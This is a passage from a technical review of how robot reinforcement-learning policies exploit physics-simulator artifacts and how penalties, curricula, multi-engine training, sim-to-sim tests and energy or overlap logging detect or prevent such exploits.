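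In one study of 100 assemblies, the policy also learned from examples. A simulated arm pulled each plug out of its socket in many ways, and the policy learned to insert the plug by imitating those paths in reverse. Average success in simulation rose to 81.5%, from 38.5% for a reimplementation of *IndustReal*. Both versions penalized simulation error, so the gain came from the imitation. Rewarding the policy for staying near a path that a part has taken may also discourage it from pushing the part through a wall, although success rates alone can't confirm this. On a real robot, the policies succeeded in 86.5% of 200 trials with 20 of the assemblies.

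Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, penalized force. If $F$ is the contact force and $F_{\text{th}}$ a threshold, the policy loses

$$\beta \max(0,\ \lVert F \rVert - F_{\text{th}})$$

at each step, where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The policy receives the threshold as an input, and training varies it, so an operator can choose a limit later without retraining. The policy also observes the contact force. Unlike *IndustReal*, the system randomized dynamics, including friction, mass and controller gains. The main text doesn't mention a penetration check.

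*FORGE* removes parts of its method and tests the resulting policies on a real arm, with 45 trials for each entry below. It runs the policy without a force penalty at two controller gains, so that policy has two results.

| Training | 8 mm peg | Gear | M16 nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 98% | 69% |
| No force penalty | 64% and 71% | 82% and 73% | Nut always slipped |
| No dynamics randomization | 91% | 87% | 56% |
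| *IndustReal* | 82% | 87% | 36% |
| No force sensing, force penalty or dynamics randomization | 64% | 69% | 40% |

The force penalty helped on all three tasks, while dynamics randomization had a less consistent effect on success. The full method also pushed more gently than *IndustReal*, averaging 5.5 newtons on the peg, compared with 9.5. These results support limiting force on real parts, which slip when a robot presses too hard. They are weaker evidence about simulator artifacts, because the experimenters didn't check whether policies trained without the penalty had relied on one. The comparison with *IndustReal* also isn't a fair test of penetration rules against force penalties, because the *IndustReal* policies had no force or velocity observations.

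*ConCent* (2026) notes that the *IndustReal* approach needs exact computer models of the parts and a known target position, and tries to avoid this requirement by inferring the important contacts from a real demonstration. *SPARR* (2026) starts with a policy trained in simulation, which it reports typically succeeds in up to about 80% of real attempts, and then trains a correction on the physical robot. The reward for the correction comes from real contacts, so exploiting a simulator artifact can't increase it. This method requires training time on the robot for each set of parts.

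Two papers from September 2026 report better transfer. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with force feedback on a single simulated task with a hexagonal part, and it succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight real tasks it had not trained on. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) reports 93.3% success on four real tasks, only 2.7 percentage points below simulation. Based on its comparisons, the paper attributes most of the transfer to tying camera and force signals to the robot's sense of its own joints. These results suggest that shared contact artifacts need not ruin a policy, even at tight clearances. But a high success rate doesn't show which safeguard was responsible, or whether the policy ever found an artifact worth exploiting during training.

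### Penalties on force, energy and sudden movement

A force penalty has to allow the force the task requires. Noseworthy and colleagues tested a snap-fit buckle that needed 15 newtons, twice their usual threshold of 7.5. They started at 7.5 and raised the threshold by 5 newtons after each attempt until the policy predicted it had succeeded. The buckle went in during all ten tests, nearly always on the third attempt. A fixed threshold of 7.5 newtons would have been too low to insert the buckle, and one high enough would also have let the robot push harder while the parts were still misaligned.

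The penalty also depends on the contact forces the simulator computes. If a soft simulated wall lets the peg sink in at 7 newtons, a penalty that starts above 7.5 newtons doesn't discourage the exploit. A fast part that tunnels through a wall without the simulator detecting contact produces no contact force.

Energy penalties have a different gap. Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Parkour Learning*, trained four-legged robots to climb, leap and crawl with a reward that included

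$$r_{\text{energy}} = -\alpha \sum_j |\tau_j \dot{q}_j|^2,$$

where $\tau_j$ is the torque at joint $j$ and $\dot{q}_j$ its speed. Their product is the mechanical power at the joint, so the term makes violent motor action expensive. It would probably have made Sims's twitching swimmers less attractive, but it doesn't count energy that the engine supplies by mistake. When PhysX threw the 10-gram can out of its basket at 8.77 metres per second, the can gained about 0.4 joules, and no motor had done any work. If a robot could obtain such a push, an energy penalty would favour it over honest movement, because it would travel further for less motor power.

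Developers can also penalize sudden changes in a policy's commands, for example with

$$r_{\text{change}} = -\beta \lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert^2,$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. This discourages rapid twitching and vibration, but it also makes quick corrections expensive, such as a step to recover from a stumble. A steady shove costs almost nothing after it begins, because the command hardly changes.

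The size of the penalty is hard to choose. If the shove earns 6 more reward than a legitimate push, it still earns more after a penalty of 5. A very large penalty can make the policy avoid contact altogether, so that it never learns the task.

In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by adding a penalty late in training. They trained an arm to insert pegs using only its joint sensors and its own past actions, without a camera or force sensor. Once the policy had learned the task, they began to penalize joint speeds and motor torques above one sixth of the hardware's limits. The policy can explore freely at first, but if it already relies on an artifact when the penalty starts, the penalty has to train it out of behavior that succeeds in simulation.

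None of these penalties would have stopped box surfing in hide-and-seek, which required no overlap, large forces or sudden movement. A penalty limits only the quantity it measures, so the policy can still learn to exploit other simulator errors.

### Ending the episode or changing the simulator

A developer can end the episode when the policy breaks a rule, instead of subtracting reward. Bronars and colleagues did this when the part moved far from its target. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) cites a method for legged robots called "Constraints as Terminations". In the peg task, an episode could end as soon as the peg sank a millimetre into the wall. The shove would then end the episode before the success check, and the policy would learn from the low return. It would learn nothing if the episode were discarded.

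Ending an episode when the policy breaks a rule can backfire if ordinary steps have negative reward. A policy that loses 1 per step would lose 100 in a full episode of 100 steps, but only 10 if it broke the rule at step 10, so it could learn to break the rule to end the episode early. Zhuang and colleagues gave their robots a constant bonus of 2 for every step, which makes ending early less rewarding. Even with such a bonus, a strict rule can stop useful attempts before the policy has learned to complete them, and any artifact that doesn't break the rule can still be exploited.

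Limiting the engine's depenetration speed weakens one artifact without changing the reward. In the tests with the can and basket, a low enough limit stopped the throws, but the objects then stayed overlapped for longer, which gives a policy more time to exploit the overlap itself. The limit is therefore more suitable for a walking robot that might launch itself off the floor than for a peg that might slide through a wall.

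Repairing the fault is better when the developer knows what it is. Sims patched his collision code, and researchers have since repaired the PhysX threshold that caused false contacts. Bronars and colleagues concentrated on collision shapes. Automatic tools that cut a hollow part into convex pieces can leave material inside the hole. The experimenters dropped a centred peg from a height of 1 millimetre onto the plate that each existing method produced at its default setting, and in every case the peg stopped on the rim or jammed.

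Their own program, mjfit, draws the hole's outline as a polygon just outside the true curve and cuts the plate around it into exact convex pieces. The remaining error can only make the fit slightly looser. For a round hole with $n$ sides and a clearance of $c$, the extra gap at the corners is

$$c\left(\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/n)} - 1\right),$$

or about 0.02 millimetres for 16 sides and a clearance of 1 millimetre.

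They combined this repair with randomization of the contact itself. In their main experiments, they varied friction from 0.5 to 2.0 and the time constant with which MuJoCo removes an overlap from 3.5 to 7.1 milliseconds. Developers rarely vary contact parameters other than friction. The final policy, trained with even wider ranges, inserted real pegs in 73% of 237 trials without being given the hole's position. Those trials didn't compare exact collision shapes with approximate ones, so they don't show how much the repair contributed.

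To repair an engine, someone has to find the fault and understand the code. Fixing one fault also leaves others in place, as William Punch found when the search for carbon structures broke one physical law after another. A repair may also slow the simulation, although mjfit was both faster and more accurate than the alternatives in its developers' tests.

### Letting the robot pass through obstacles at first

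Zhuang and colleagues did nearly the opposite of *IndustReal*. They deliberately made obstacles penetrable at the start of training, so a robot that couldn't yet climb a box could pass through it and reach the reward on the other side. With solid obstacles, a policy can get stuck in front of the box and never complete a climb.

The training had two stages. In the soft stage, the simulator tested points throughout the robot's body and penalized those inside an obstacle:

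$$r_{\text{overlap}} = -v_x \sum_{i \in I} \left(w_1 + w_2 d_i\right).$$

Here $I$ is the set of points inside an obstacle, $d_i$ is the depth of point $i$, and $v_x$ is the robot's forward speed. Each point adds a fixed amount $w_1$ and a further $w_2$ for each unit of depth. The fixed amount makes the penalty grow with the volume of the overlap. If a robot's average penalty was low enough, its next obstacle was slightly harder, and if it was too high, the next one was easier. The boxes for climbing ranged from 0.2 to 0.45 metres high. In the second stage, the obstacles became solid and the penetration penalty was removed.

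The factor $v_x$ is there because of an exploit. Suppose a robot loses $c$ per second while it is inside an obstacle of thickness $L$. Crossing at speed $v$ takes $L/v$ seconds, so the total penalty is

$$c \cdot \frac{L}{v},$$

and sprinting twice as fast halves it. Multiplying the penalty by the speed gives $cv \cdot L/v = cL$, which is the same at any speed. Without this correction, the robots could have learned to run through the obstacles as fast as possible instead of climbing them.

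Under the corrected formula, a robot that stands still inside an obstacle has $v_x = 0$ and receives no penalty, and one that moves backwards gets a reward. The other reward terms favour forward movement at about 1 metre per second, which should discourage both behaviours. *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024) removes the reward for moving backwards by multiplying each point's depth by the magnitude of that point's velocity, which can't be negative.

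That system also uses the penalty to keep its humanoid robot away from the edges of obstacles. The robot tended to use the very edge when it leapt, where a small motor error would make it miss, so the developers added invisible obstacles and penalized the robot for entering them. A real robot can step on an edge, so the behaviour wasn't necessarily a simulator artifact, but its return in simulation depended on a precision that real motors lack.

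For Zhuang and colleagues, the soft stage made the hardest skills possible. They compared policies that received exact information about each obstacle, over 100 simulated trials and three training seeds:

| Skill | Success with the soft stage | Success with solid obstacles throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 95% | 0% |
| Leaping | 82% | 0% |
| Crawling | 100% | 93% |
| Squeezing through a gap | 100% | 86% |

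On a real robot, a single camera-based policy that learned from these skills climbed a 0.40-metre obstacle and leapt a 0.60-metre gap, with 80% success at each in sets of ten trials. But the soft stage was meant to help the policy explore, and training with and without it was compared only in simulation. That comparison doesn't show that the soft stage protects against contact errors.

The solid stage is essential because the soft stage teaches the policy that it can pass through obstacles. Zhuang and colleagues write that penetration is impossible once the obstacles are solid. But their simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on PhysX, which doesn't guarantee this, and the solid stage has no penalty to discourage any remaining overlap. A developer could keep the penalty in the solid stage, though that might make the robot avoid contact it needs for climbing.

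The extra stage also takes work to design, and it may not be necessary. *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots* (2023), which appeared within weeks of *Robot Parkour Learning*, calls the soft-to-solid curriculum complex and uses a simpler training scheme. Its robot jumped onto obstacles twice its height and across gaps twice its length, compared with about one and a half times for Zhuang and colleagues' robot. The projects also used different rewards and gave their policies different observations during training, so the higher and longer jumps don't show that soft obstacles were a disadvantage.

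## Training and testing in several physics engines

Zhuang and colleagues used only PhysX to simulate the solid obstacles their robots learned to climb, so any contact error in PhysX was present in every episode. Moving a policy to another engine replaces the contact solver, the integrator and the collision routines at once, so developers don't have to know beforehand which of them is at fault. Some developers run sim-to-sim tests on a finished policy in another engine, and a few train the policy in several engines from the start.

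### What has to match

For a walking robot, a sim-to-sim test goes roughly like this:

1. Build the same robot and scene in the second engine, with the same masses, joint limits, collision shapes and ground.
2. Copy the motor controller. The policy usually outputs a target angle for each joint, and a controller turns the target into a torque, $\tau = k_p (q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d \dot{q}$. Both gains have to be the same, and so do the torque limits and delays.
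3. Set the time step so that the policy acts at the same rate as before.
4. Give the policy its observations in the order, units and reference frames it trained with, and translate its actions back.
5. Run the unchanged policy for many episodes in both engines, and score them with the same rule.

Small mistakes in these steps can ruin the result. An angle in degrees is 57 times too large for an engine that expects radians. Joint order can also differ. According to NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases*, Isaac Gym lists a robot's joints limb by limb, while Isaac Sim lists them level by level, starting at the body. For a two-legged robot, Isaac Gym's order would be left hip, left knee, right hip, right knee, and Isaac Sim's would be left hip, right hip, left knee, right knee. If the developer forgets to reorder them, the left knee's command goes to the right hip, and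 the robot falls over at once for a reason unrelated to the physics. NVIDIA's *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer* describes a script that works out the reordering between PhysX and Newton, a newer engine, for walking tasks.

Timing errors are harder to see. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* examined the Robotic World Model, a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot, and found that the model's released evaluation code supplied every joint command one step late. This raised the model's one-step prediction error by 55%. The audit found the mistake because all twelve recorded commands were exactly zero at each reset, which a policy network would almost never output.

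Contact behavior can't always be matched exactly between engines. PhysX's maximum depenetration speed and MuJoCo's contact time constant are different kinds of setting, and the same friction coefficient can produce different sliding, as the fits to tossed cubes showed. Engines may also differ in what they can randomize. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system with two interchangeable engines, only one of which can randomize the robot's inertia. If a task includes a variation that the engine doesn't support, the system can drop it and log the omission, so two runs with the same settings file may train on different distributions.

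Matching the two engines carefully makes a drop in score easier to interpret, but it also copies mistakes from one to the other. If the robot description has the wrong mass, both engines will use it. If a long time step lets a ball tunnel through a thin wall in one engine, the same may happen in the other. It would therefore make sense to repeat the test after a matched run, using a shorter time step in the second engine.

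### False alarms and misses

NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* recommends the sim-to-sim test to check that a policy has not overfitted to one engine, and suggests that a policy that passes is much more likely to work on a real robot. This is plausible, but a drop in performance in the second engine may come from an artifact there that works against the policy, or from a setup mistake, rather than from an exploit or harmless specialization.

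When performance drops to nearly zero in a second simulator, the problem may still be easy to fix. In *SimEX* (2026), a coding agent wrote robot programs in one simulator, and a second simulator stood in for the real robot. The two differed in their physics, contact solvers, object models, rendering and system parameters. Two methods that brought the same set of tools from the first simulator started near zero in the second, but both improved sharply after one attempt and one repair. A trained policy network might have been harder to repair than these programs, which an agent could edit. Because the simulators differed in so many ways, the initial drop is weak evidence about contact physics in particular.

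Testing in a second simulator produced a more serious false alarm for Hu and colleagues' six-legged robot. The policy that worked on the real robot jittered in the Webots simulator, while a worse policy did well there, so anyone choosing between them by their Webots results would have picked the worse one.

Testing in a second simulator can miss an exploit when both simulators contain the same artifact. Once the crooked peg is deep enough, it would go through its block in any engine that separates bodies along the shortest displacement. Box surfing came from a rule that the developers had added on top of MuJoCo. If they had moved hide-and-seek to PhysX, they would probably have moved the rule too, and the seekers could have kept surfing. Developers would probably also carry over faulty reward code and success checks.

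In a hypothetical case, 10% of policies depend on an exploit, and 80% of these fail the test, but so do 20% of the others. Only about 31% of the policies that fail would then depend on an exploit, as would about 3% of those that pass, down from 10% of all policies. The test would help a developer decide which policies to examine more closely, but failing it would be a poor reason to discard one. A developer can reduce false alarms by first running the second engine with a policy known to work on the real robot. If that policy also fails, the setup or the engine is the more likely cause.

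### From Isaac Gym to MuJoCo

In *Humanoid-Gym*, an influential early example, Gu, Wang and Chen (2024) trained walking policies for two humanoid robots, 1.2 and 1.65 metres tall. They trained in 8,192 parallel environments in Isaac Gym, randomizing friction from 0.1 to 2.0, delays up to 10 milliseconds, payload and motor strength. Before putting the policies on the robots, they tested them in MuJoCo, on flat ground and on uneven ground much harder than the training terrain. They trained in Isaac Gym because it was fast and tested in MuJoCo because they considered it more accurate, though slower.

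The researchers adjusted MuJoCo until a simulated leg following a sine wave moved almost exactly like the real one. They also plotted joint angle against joint speed for the left knee and ankle over five seconds of walking, and MuJoCo's curves were closer to the robot's than Isaac Gym's were. These results support using the adjusted MuJoCo model as a test, but they aren't a fair comparison of the two engines, because the researchers reported adjusting only MuJoCo.

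*From Language to Locomotion* (2025) cites Humanoid-Gym as showing that MuJoCo is more realistic than Isaac Gym, and follows the same sequence, from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo to the real robot, with a different humanoid. MuJoCo may not be more realistic for another robot if nobody has repeated the calibration for it. In the tests with tossed cubes, after all, MuJoCo predicted impacts less accurately than Drake or Bullet.

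Gu and colleagues suggested that people without a robot could validate their policies this way, though those people would have to rely on a calibration that someone else did on the same robot. Gu and colleagues also gave no success rates for MuJoCo or the real world and said only that the robots managed both terrains. It therefore remained unknown how often policies that passed in MuJoCo also passed on the robot.

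### Two engines, both directions

Jia and colleagues measured how well policies transferred in both directions between MuJoCoUni, a version of MuJoCo that runs many simulations in parallel, and MotrixSim, which has its own physics. For each of four tasks with the G1, a humanoid made by Unitree, they trained one policy in each engine and ran every policy for 100 episodes in both. An episode counted as a success if it didn't terminate early. For the tasks where the robot had to copy a recorded motion, they also measured the average error in the position of its joints.

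| Task | Trained in | Success in the same / other engine | Position error in the same / other engine | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | MotrixSim | 100% / 100% | – | −0.7% |
| Walking | MuJoCoUni | 100% / 100% | – | −0.1% |
| Dance | MotrixSim | 100% / 100% | 21.7 / 21.9 mm | −0.2% |
| Dance | MuJoCoUni | 100% / 100% | 19.7 / 20.4 mm | less than −0.1% |
| Shuttle run | MotrixSim | 100% / 92% | 51.5 / 56.8 mm | −7.7% |
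| Shuttle run | MuJoCoUni | 97% / 91% | 51.9 / 53.2 mm | −2.1% |
| Wall flip | MotrixSim | 100% / 100% | 44.7 / 59.6 mm | −5.9% |
| Wall flip | MuJoCoUni | 100% / 100% | 43.1 / 62.0 mm | −3.9% |

Walking and dancing hardly changed, so the success of these policies very probably did not depend on an artifact that only one of the engines has. It could still have depended on an artifact that both engines share.

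Every wall flip attempt succeeded in both engines, but the position error grew by 33% in one direction and 44% in the other. A developer who looked only at success would have missed this. The engines may handle a hard push against the wall slightly differently, with each policy adapted to its own engine, or the policies may have learned a mild exploit. These results aren't enough to tell which.

Testing in both directions also helps show whether the second engine is harder. On the shuttle run, the MotrixSim policy's success rate dropped by 8 percentage points when it moved to MuJoCoUni. But the policy trained in MuJoCoUni succeeded in only 97% of episodes there, so perhaps 3 of those 8 points reflect a harder simulation and 5 reflect the change of engine. This is only a rough estimate, with one policy per engine and 100 episodes each. The MuJoCoUni policy's drop from 97% to 91% when it moved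 to MotrixSim could be due to chance.

Jia and colleagues conclude that the policies generalize across the two engines, which seems right for these tasks. This may not hold elsewhere, because another group found very large drops in performance between engines for the same robot.

### Training in three engines at once

Parameter randomization leaves a physics engine's assumptions in place. To keep a policy from depending on one engine's assumptions, *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a single policy for the G1 in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis at the same time. Each engine runs as a separate program. A layer between the engines and the training code matches the engines' robot description, friction, controller gains and time step as far as possible, and converts observations and actions to a common format. Each policy update uses episodes from all the engines.

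The task was to copy 14 recorded human motions. An attempt failed if the average position error of the body ever exceeded half a metre. MuJoCo was not used in training and served as the main test. The table shows success rates for some of the combinations, in percent:

| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100.0 | 32.1 | 50.0 |
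| Isaac Sim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 3.6 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 12.1 |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| All three | 92.9 | 100.0 | 56.4 |

The headline result is a 52.8% improvement in MuJoCo over training in Isaac Sim alone. This figure is in percentage points, because adding the reported gains over Isaac Sim, Isaac Gym and Genesis (52.8, 6.4 and 44.3) to their baselines gives 56.4% each time. In relative terms the success rate rose almost sixteenfold, but only because it was 3.6% with Isaac Sim alone. Switching from Isaac Sim to Isaac Gym would have gained 46.4 of the 52.8 points.

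The gain of 6.4 points over Isaac Gym is a better measure of what mixing added in MuJoCo, but a single motion could account for it. With 14 motions, raising one from 10% to 100% success would raise the average by 6.4 points.

Training in two engines didn't always help. The policy trained in Isaac Sim and Genesis did slightly worse in MuJoCo than the one trained in Genesis alone. In Isaac Gym, however, it succeeded in 40.0% of attempts, while the policies trained in just one of the two engines succeeded in 14.3% and 4.3%. This is probably the experiment's best evidence for the method, since neither engine could have produced the gain by itself.

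The transfers between single engines also give reason for caution in interpreting sim-to-sim tests. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both run on PhysX, yet a policy that succeeded every time in Isaac Gym succeeded in only 32.1% of attempts in Isaac Sim, where the policy trained in Genesis did much better. Contact artifacts seem unlikely to explain this pattern. Differences in engine versions, default settings or the simulated motors could produce it, but a developer who saw only the drop might have blamed the contact solver.

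Lei and colleagues compared their method with ordinary parameter randomization on only one motion. Policies trained with randomization in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo, as did a policy trained in both engines without randomization. The policy trained in all three engines succeeded every time. Adding the third engine made a striking difference, but one motion isn't enough to show that training in several engines generally beats randomization. The large table apparently has no randomized baselines.

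Training in all the engines in parallel worked better than training in them one after another. In a separate comparison on five motions, sequential training improved success in unfamiliar engines by at most 4.9% and lowered success in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. The policy tended to forget the earlier engines. Parallel training took 5.0 seconds per round of updates, compared with 4.7 seconds for Genesis alone and 2.1 seconds for Isaac Gym alone.

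The researchers also tested policies trained in several engine combinations on a real G1, and report that all of them worked without further training. They give no success rates or tracking errors, and no result for a policy trained in a single engine. The policies were also trained with parameter randomization. The trials show that such policies can run on the robot, but not that the additional engines made any difference.

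### Is a mixture of engines closer to reality?

*PolySim* also offers a mathematical argument. For a situation $s$ and action $a$, let $T_0$ be the real distribution over next states and $T_i$ the distribution in engine $i$. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between two distributions is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one into the other. An engine's worst error is then

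$$\Delta_i = \sup_{s,a} W_1\big(T_0(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T_i(\cdot \mid s,a)\big),$$

and the difference between any policy's simulated and real return is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, L_V\, \Delta_i,$$

where $L_V$ limits how steeply the real expected return changes with the state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the first factor is 99. $L_V$ can be very large as well, because for a robot on the edge of falling, a centimetre may decide the whole episode.

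The theorem concerns a mixture $Q$ that draws engine $i$ with probability $w_i$. According to the theorem, for any set of policies, the largest gap between simulated and real return is no larger under $Q$ than under the best single engine.

The proof doesn't establish this. It assumes that some mixture has a smaller worst error than any single engine, and then takes $Q$ to be the best possible mixture. Finding that mixture would require knowing the real dynamics, but in training the developer picks the weights without knowing them. The proof also compares only upper limits on the gap, and a smaller upper limit for the mixture doesn't mean that its actual gap is smaller. To get around this, the proof asserts that some policies come arbitrarily close to the limit, but nothing guarantees that the chosen set contains such policies.

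A small example tests both the theorem and the intuition behind it. Physics engines are mostly deterministic, so in a given situation reality leads to one state $x_0$ and engine $i$ to one state $x_i$. All of the mixture's probability has to move to $x_0$, and its distance from reality is

$$W_1 = \sum_i w_i\, d(x_0, x_i),$$

the weighted mean of the engines' own distances. It can never be smaller than the smallest of them. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel: if one engine puts a foot 2 centimetres too far left and the other 2 centimetres too far right, the mixture is still 2 centimetres off, not zero.

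Mixing reduces the worst error only if the engines go wrong in different situations:

| Situation | Error of engine A | Error of engine B | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Worst case | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Here the theorem's assumption holds, and the equal mixture is the best one. But if a policy only ever encounters the second situation, engine A predicts its return perfectly and the gap is zero, while the mixture includes engine B's error and generally has a gap above zero. The theorem therefore can't be true for every set of policies. If the engines shared an artifact, such as the same error of 2 in the same situation, every mixture would have that error too, whatever its weights.

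The mixture in the theorem also isn't what the policy trains in. The theorem draws a new engine at every step, but in *PolySim* each engine advances its own episodes. What gets averaged in training is the return. With $B_i(\theta)$ for the bonus that engine $i$ adds to a policy's real return, the average bonus is

$$B(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, B_i(\theta).$$

This gives a simpler argument for using several engines. With the earlier returns for the peg task and three equally weighted engines, the shove averages 0.4 if one engine has the artifact, 0.7 if two do and 1.0 if all three do. Careful insertion, at 0.8, has a higher average return unless all three engines have the artifact. Two engines would be enough, as long as the peg can't pass through the block in the second.

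If careful insertion earns only 0.5 early in training, an artifact in two of the three engines is enough to make shoving earn more on average. Two of *PolySim*'s three engines rely on PhysX, so they could share such an artifact. A policy with memory could also learn to recognize the engine and shove only where shoving works.

Drawing a new engine at every step, as in the theorem, would make recognizing the engine useless to the agent, much as fresh random predictions did in the learned Doom game. Switching physics engines this way would be awkward, because an engine with hard contact might treat the slight overlaps that MuJoCo allows as errors and push the bodies apart.

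### The policy that walked in the less accurate simulator

The audit of the Robotic World Model gives reason to doubt that a simulator with smaller errors is a better place to train or test a policy. Comparisons of engines by their errors rely on that assumption. The audit moved policies between three kinds of simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot: the released network, newly trained networks, and a physics model that the auditor built by hand in MuJoCo. It did not include tests on a real robot.

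Robotic World Model released a walking policy along with its network. The auditor first used this policy to check the MuJoCo model, where it fell in 1 of 80 episodes. Choosing among policies trained in the networks by simulated return would have put them in almost exactly the wrong order. Policies trained in three rebuilt networks had simulated returns between 3.79 and 5.13 but always fell in MuJoCo, while a policy trained in the released network had a return of 2.07 and fell in only 10% of episodes.

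The original recording lacked falls, so the auditor generated 6 million steps of new data in MuJoCo, with noisy and random movement as well as good walking, and trained more networks on it. The errors below are the differences between the networks' predictions and held-out MuJoCo episodes, in units of each quantity's usual variation. One step is 0.02 seconds. The last column shows how often the released policy fell when it ran inside each network.

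| Network | Error after 1 step | After 100 steps | After 368 steps | Released policy fell in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.122 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% of episodes |
| New, 6 million steps | 0.101 | 0.393 | 5.878 | 23% |
| New, trained twice as long | 0.087 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |

The last network predicted MuJoCo's motion better than the released network for at least two seconds. The released network had never been trained on data from this MuJoCo model. Yet the policy walked in the released network and in MuJoCo, but kept falling in the last network. A sim-to-sim test in the last network would have wrongly flagged a good policy.

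The most likely reason is feedback between the policy and the network. The error columns come from replaying recorded commands, which don't depend on the network's predictions. A policy reacts to those predictions, so a small error in the robot's tilt changes the next command, which changes the next prediction. Only the error after 368 steps, more than seven seconds, indicated a problem. According to the audit, two mistakes in training the new networks also contributed, one of which was giving too little weight to errors in tilt and vertical speed.

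A policy trained inside the first of these new networks learned to end its episodes as soon as possible, and their average length fell from 228 steps to 1. The reward included a penalty for disagreement among the network's five predictions, and they disagreed so often that the penalty outweighed any reward for walking.

The auditor then made 18 slightly different copies of the released network by training it a little further on MuJoCo data. All 18 predicted MuJoCo better than the original over 1 and 8 steps, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk in MuJoCo. At the original learning rate, 20 further training steps were enough to make the network unsuitable for training policies that could walk in MuJoCo.

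The way walking was scored also affected the rankings. An earlier part of the audit scored policies by their return in MuJoCo, and two networks whose policies stood still came third and fourth out of nine because they never fell. The auditor replaced this measure with one that compares the robot's speed and turning rate with the commanded values, so a policy that stands still scores almost nothing.

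Of the audit's quick checks, running the released policy inside a network was the best predictor of whether new policies trained there would walk. Across the original network and its 18 copies, two versions of this check had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84 with walking, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Short-range prediction error ranked the networks partly backwards. However, the auditor's main preplanned statistical tests were inconclusive, and because all 19 networks descend from one original, the check may only measure how much a copy differs from the network the policy came from. The check also requires a policy already known to work, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

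## Checking the physics of recorded episodes

A sim-to-sim test compares scores, so it can show that a policy does worse in the second engine but not which moment of the episode caused the drop. A recording can often show that moment without another engine. Developers can log what the engine computed at every physics step and rerun the same episode with one setting changed.

### What to log at each step

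A good first check is to measure the depth of every overlap between objects. If a peg overlaps its socket by 5 millimetres in a task with half a millimetre of clearance, it has gone through the material. The first step of an episode is also worth checking, because objects can start out overlapping. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* found that 650 of 2,000 stored starting states in the LIBERO benchmark placed objects inside the floor or table, up to 38 millimetres deep. MuJoCo pushed the objects out at up to 1.83 metres per second, but they came to rest before the policy acted, and success rates hardly changed.

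A useful check compares contact forces with what the motors can produce. If an arm can push with at most 50 newtons, a steady contact force of 400 newtons is suspicious, although a wedged part can multiply a force. In one LIBERO episode, a mug flew out of the gripper after MuJoCo computed a contact 243 millimetres deep between the mug and a microwave, with a force of 412 newtons. MuJoCo's own distance function gave 1.4 millimetres for the same pair.

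Energy needs some bookkeeping. Let $E_n$ be the total kinetic, gravitational and elastic energy before step $n$, and $W_n$ the work the motors do during the step. The unexplained energy is

$$G_n = E_{n+1} - E_n - W_n.$$

Friction, damping and impacts only remove energy, so $G_n$ should be zero or negative, apart from small numerical errors. A clearly positive value means the simulator has created energy. Soft contacts store energy while they are compressed and return it afterwards, so for these it is safer to sum $G_n$ over the whole contact. In one recorded episode on PhysX, a 10-gram can went from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single step while no part of the robot touched it. The can gained 2.4 joules, enough to lift it about 24 metres.

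These checks reveal some exploits and miss others:

| Behaviour | Overlap log | Energy log | Rerun with a smaller time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoving a peg through solid metal | Deep overlap for many steps | Little or no gain | Shove may still work |
| Tunnelling through a thin wall | Nothing, if the engine finds no contact | No gain | Object hits the wall |
| Launching off an overlap | Short, deep overlap | Sudden gain | Launch may remain |
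| Twitching under explicit Euler | Nothing | Steady gain | Gain shrinks |
| Box surfing | Nothing | No gain | No change |

Box surfing passes the energy check because the force that moves the agent counts as motor work. A momentum log would detect it, but would also flag every ordinary movement in hide-and-seek, because agents move by the same rule on the ground.

The extra term in the fixed-wing aircraft's equations would also have passed an energy check, because it acts at right angles to the velocity and so does no work ($v_b \cdot (\omega_b \times v_b) = 0$). Comparing the aircraft's acceleration with the forces on it would have exposed the error.

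*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) describes a more systematic version of these checks. The method starts with equations that a correct simulator must satisfy. For example, the squares of an angle's stored cosine and sine must add up to 1, and the energy of an undriven, frictionless pendulum must stay constant. A program measures how badly the recorded states violate each equation and compares this with the normal variation in a reference simulator. It then tries one physical parameter at a time to see which wrong value would explain the violation.

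The program located all 15 faults that the researchers had planted, as long as they added no observation noise. It also identified the wrong parameter in all seven cases that had only one. An ordinary statistical test on the same violations located the faults almost as well, so most of the benefit came from having the list of equations. Exact equations are available for simple pendulums and arms, but there are few for a gripper with many sliding contacts.

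Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found no evidence of changed dynamics across 350 pairs of simulator releases, but they found that Reacher, a simulated arm, gave its policy an out-of-date position. In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, the integrator's energy drift limited what the method could detect.

### Running the episode again

A smaller time step shows how much of a result comes from the step itself. If the error is proportional to the step length $h$, and $Q(h)$ is a measured result such as the final energy, the exact value is roughly

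$$Q_0 \approx 2\,Q(h/2) - Q(h).$$

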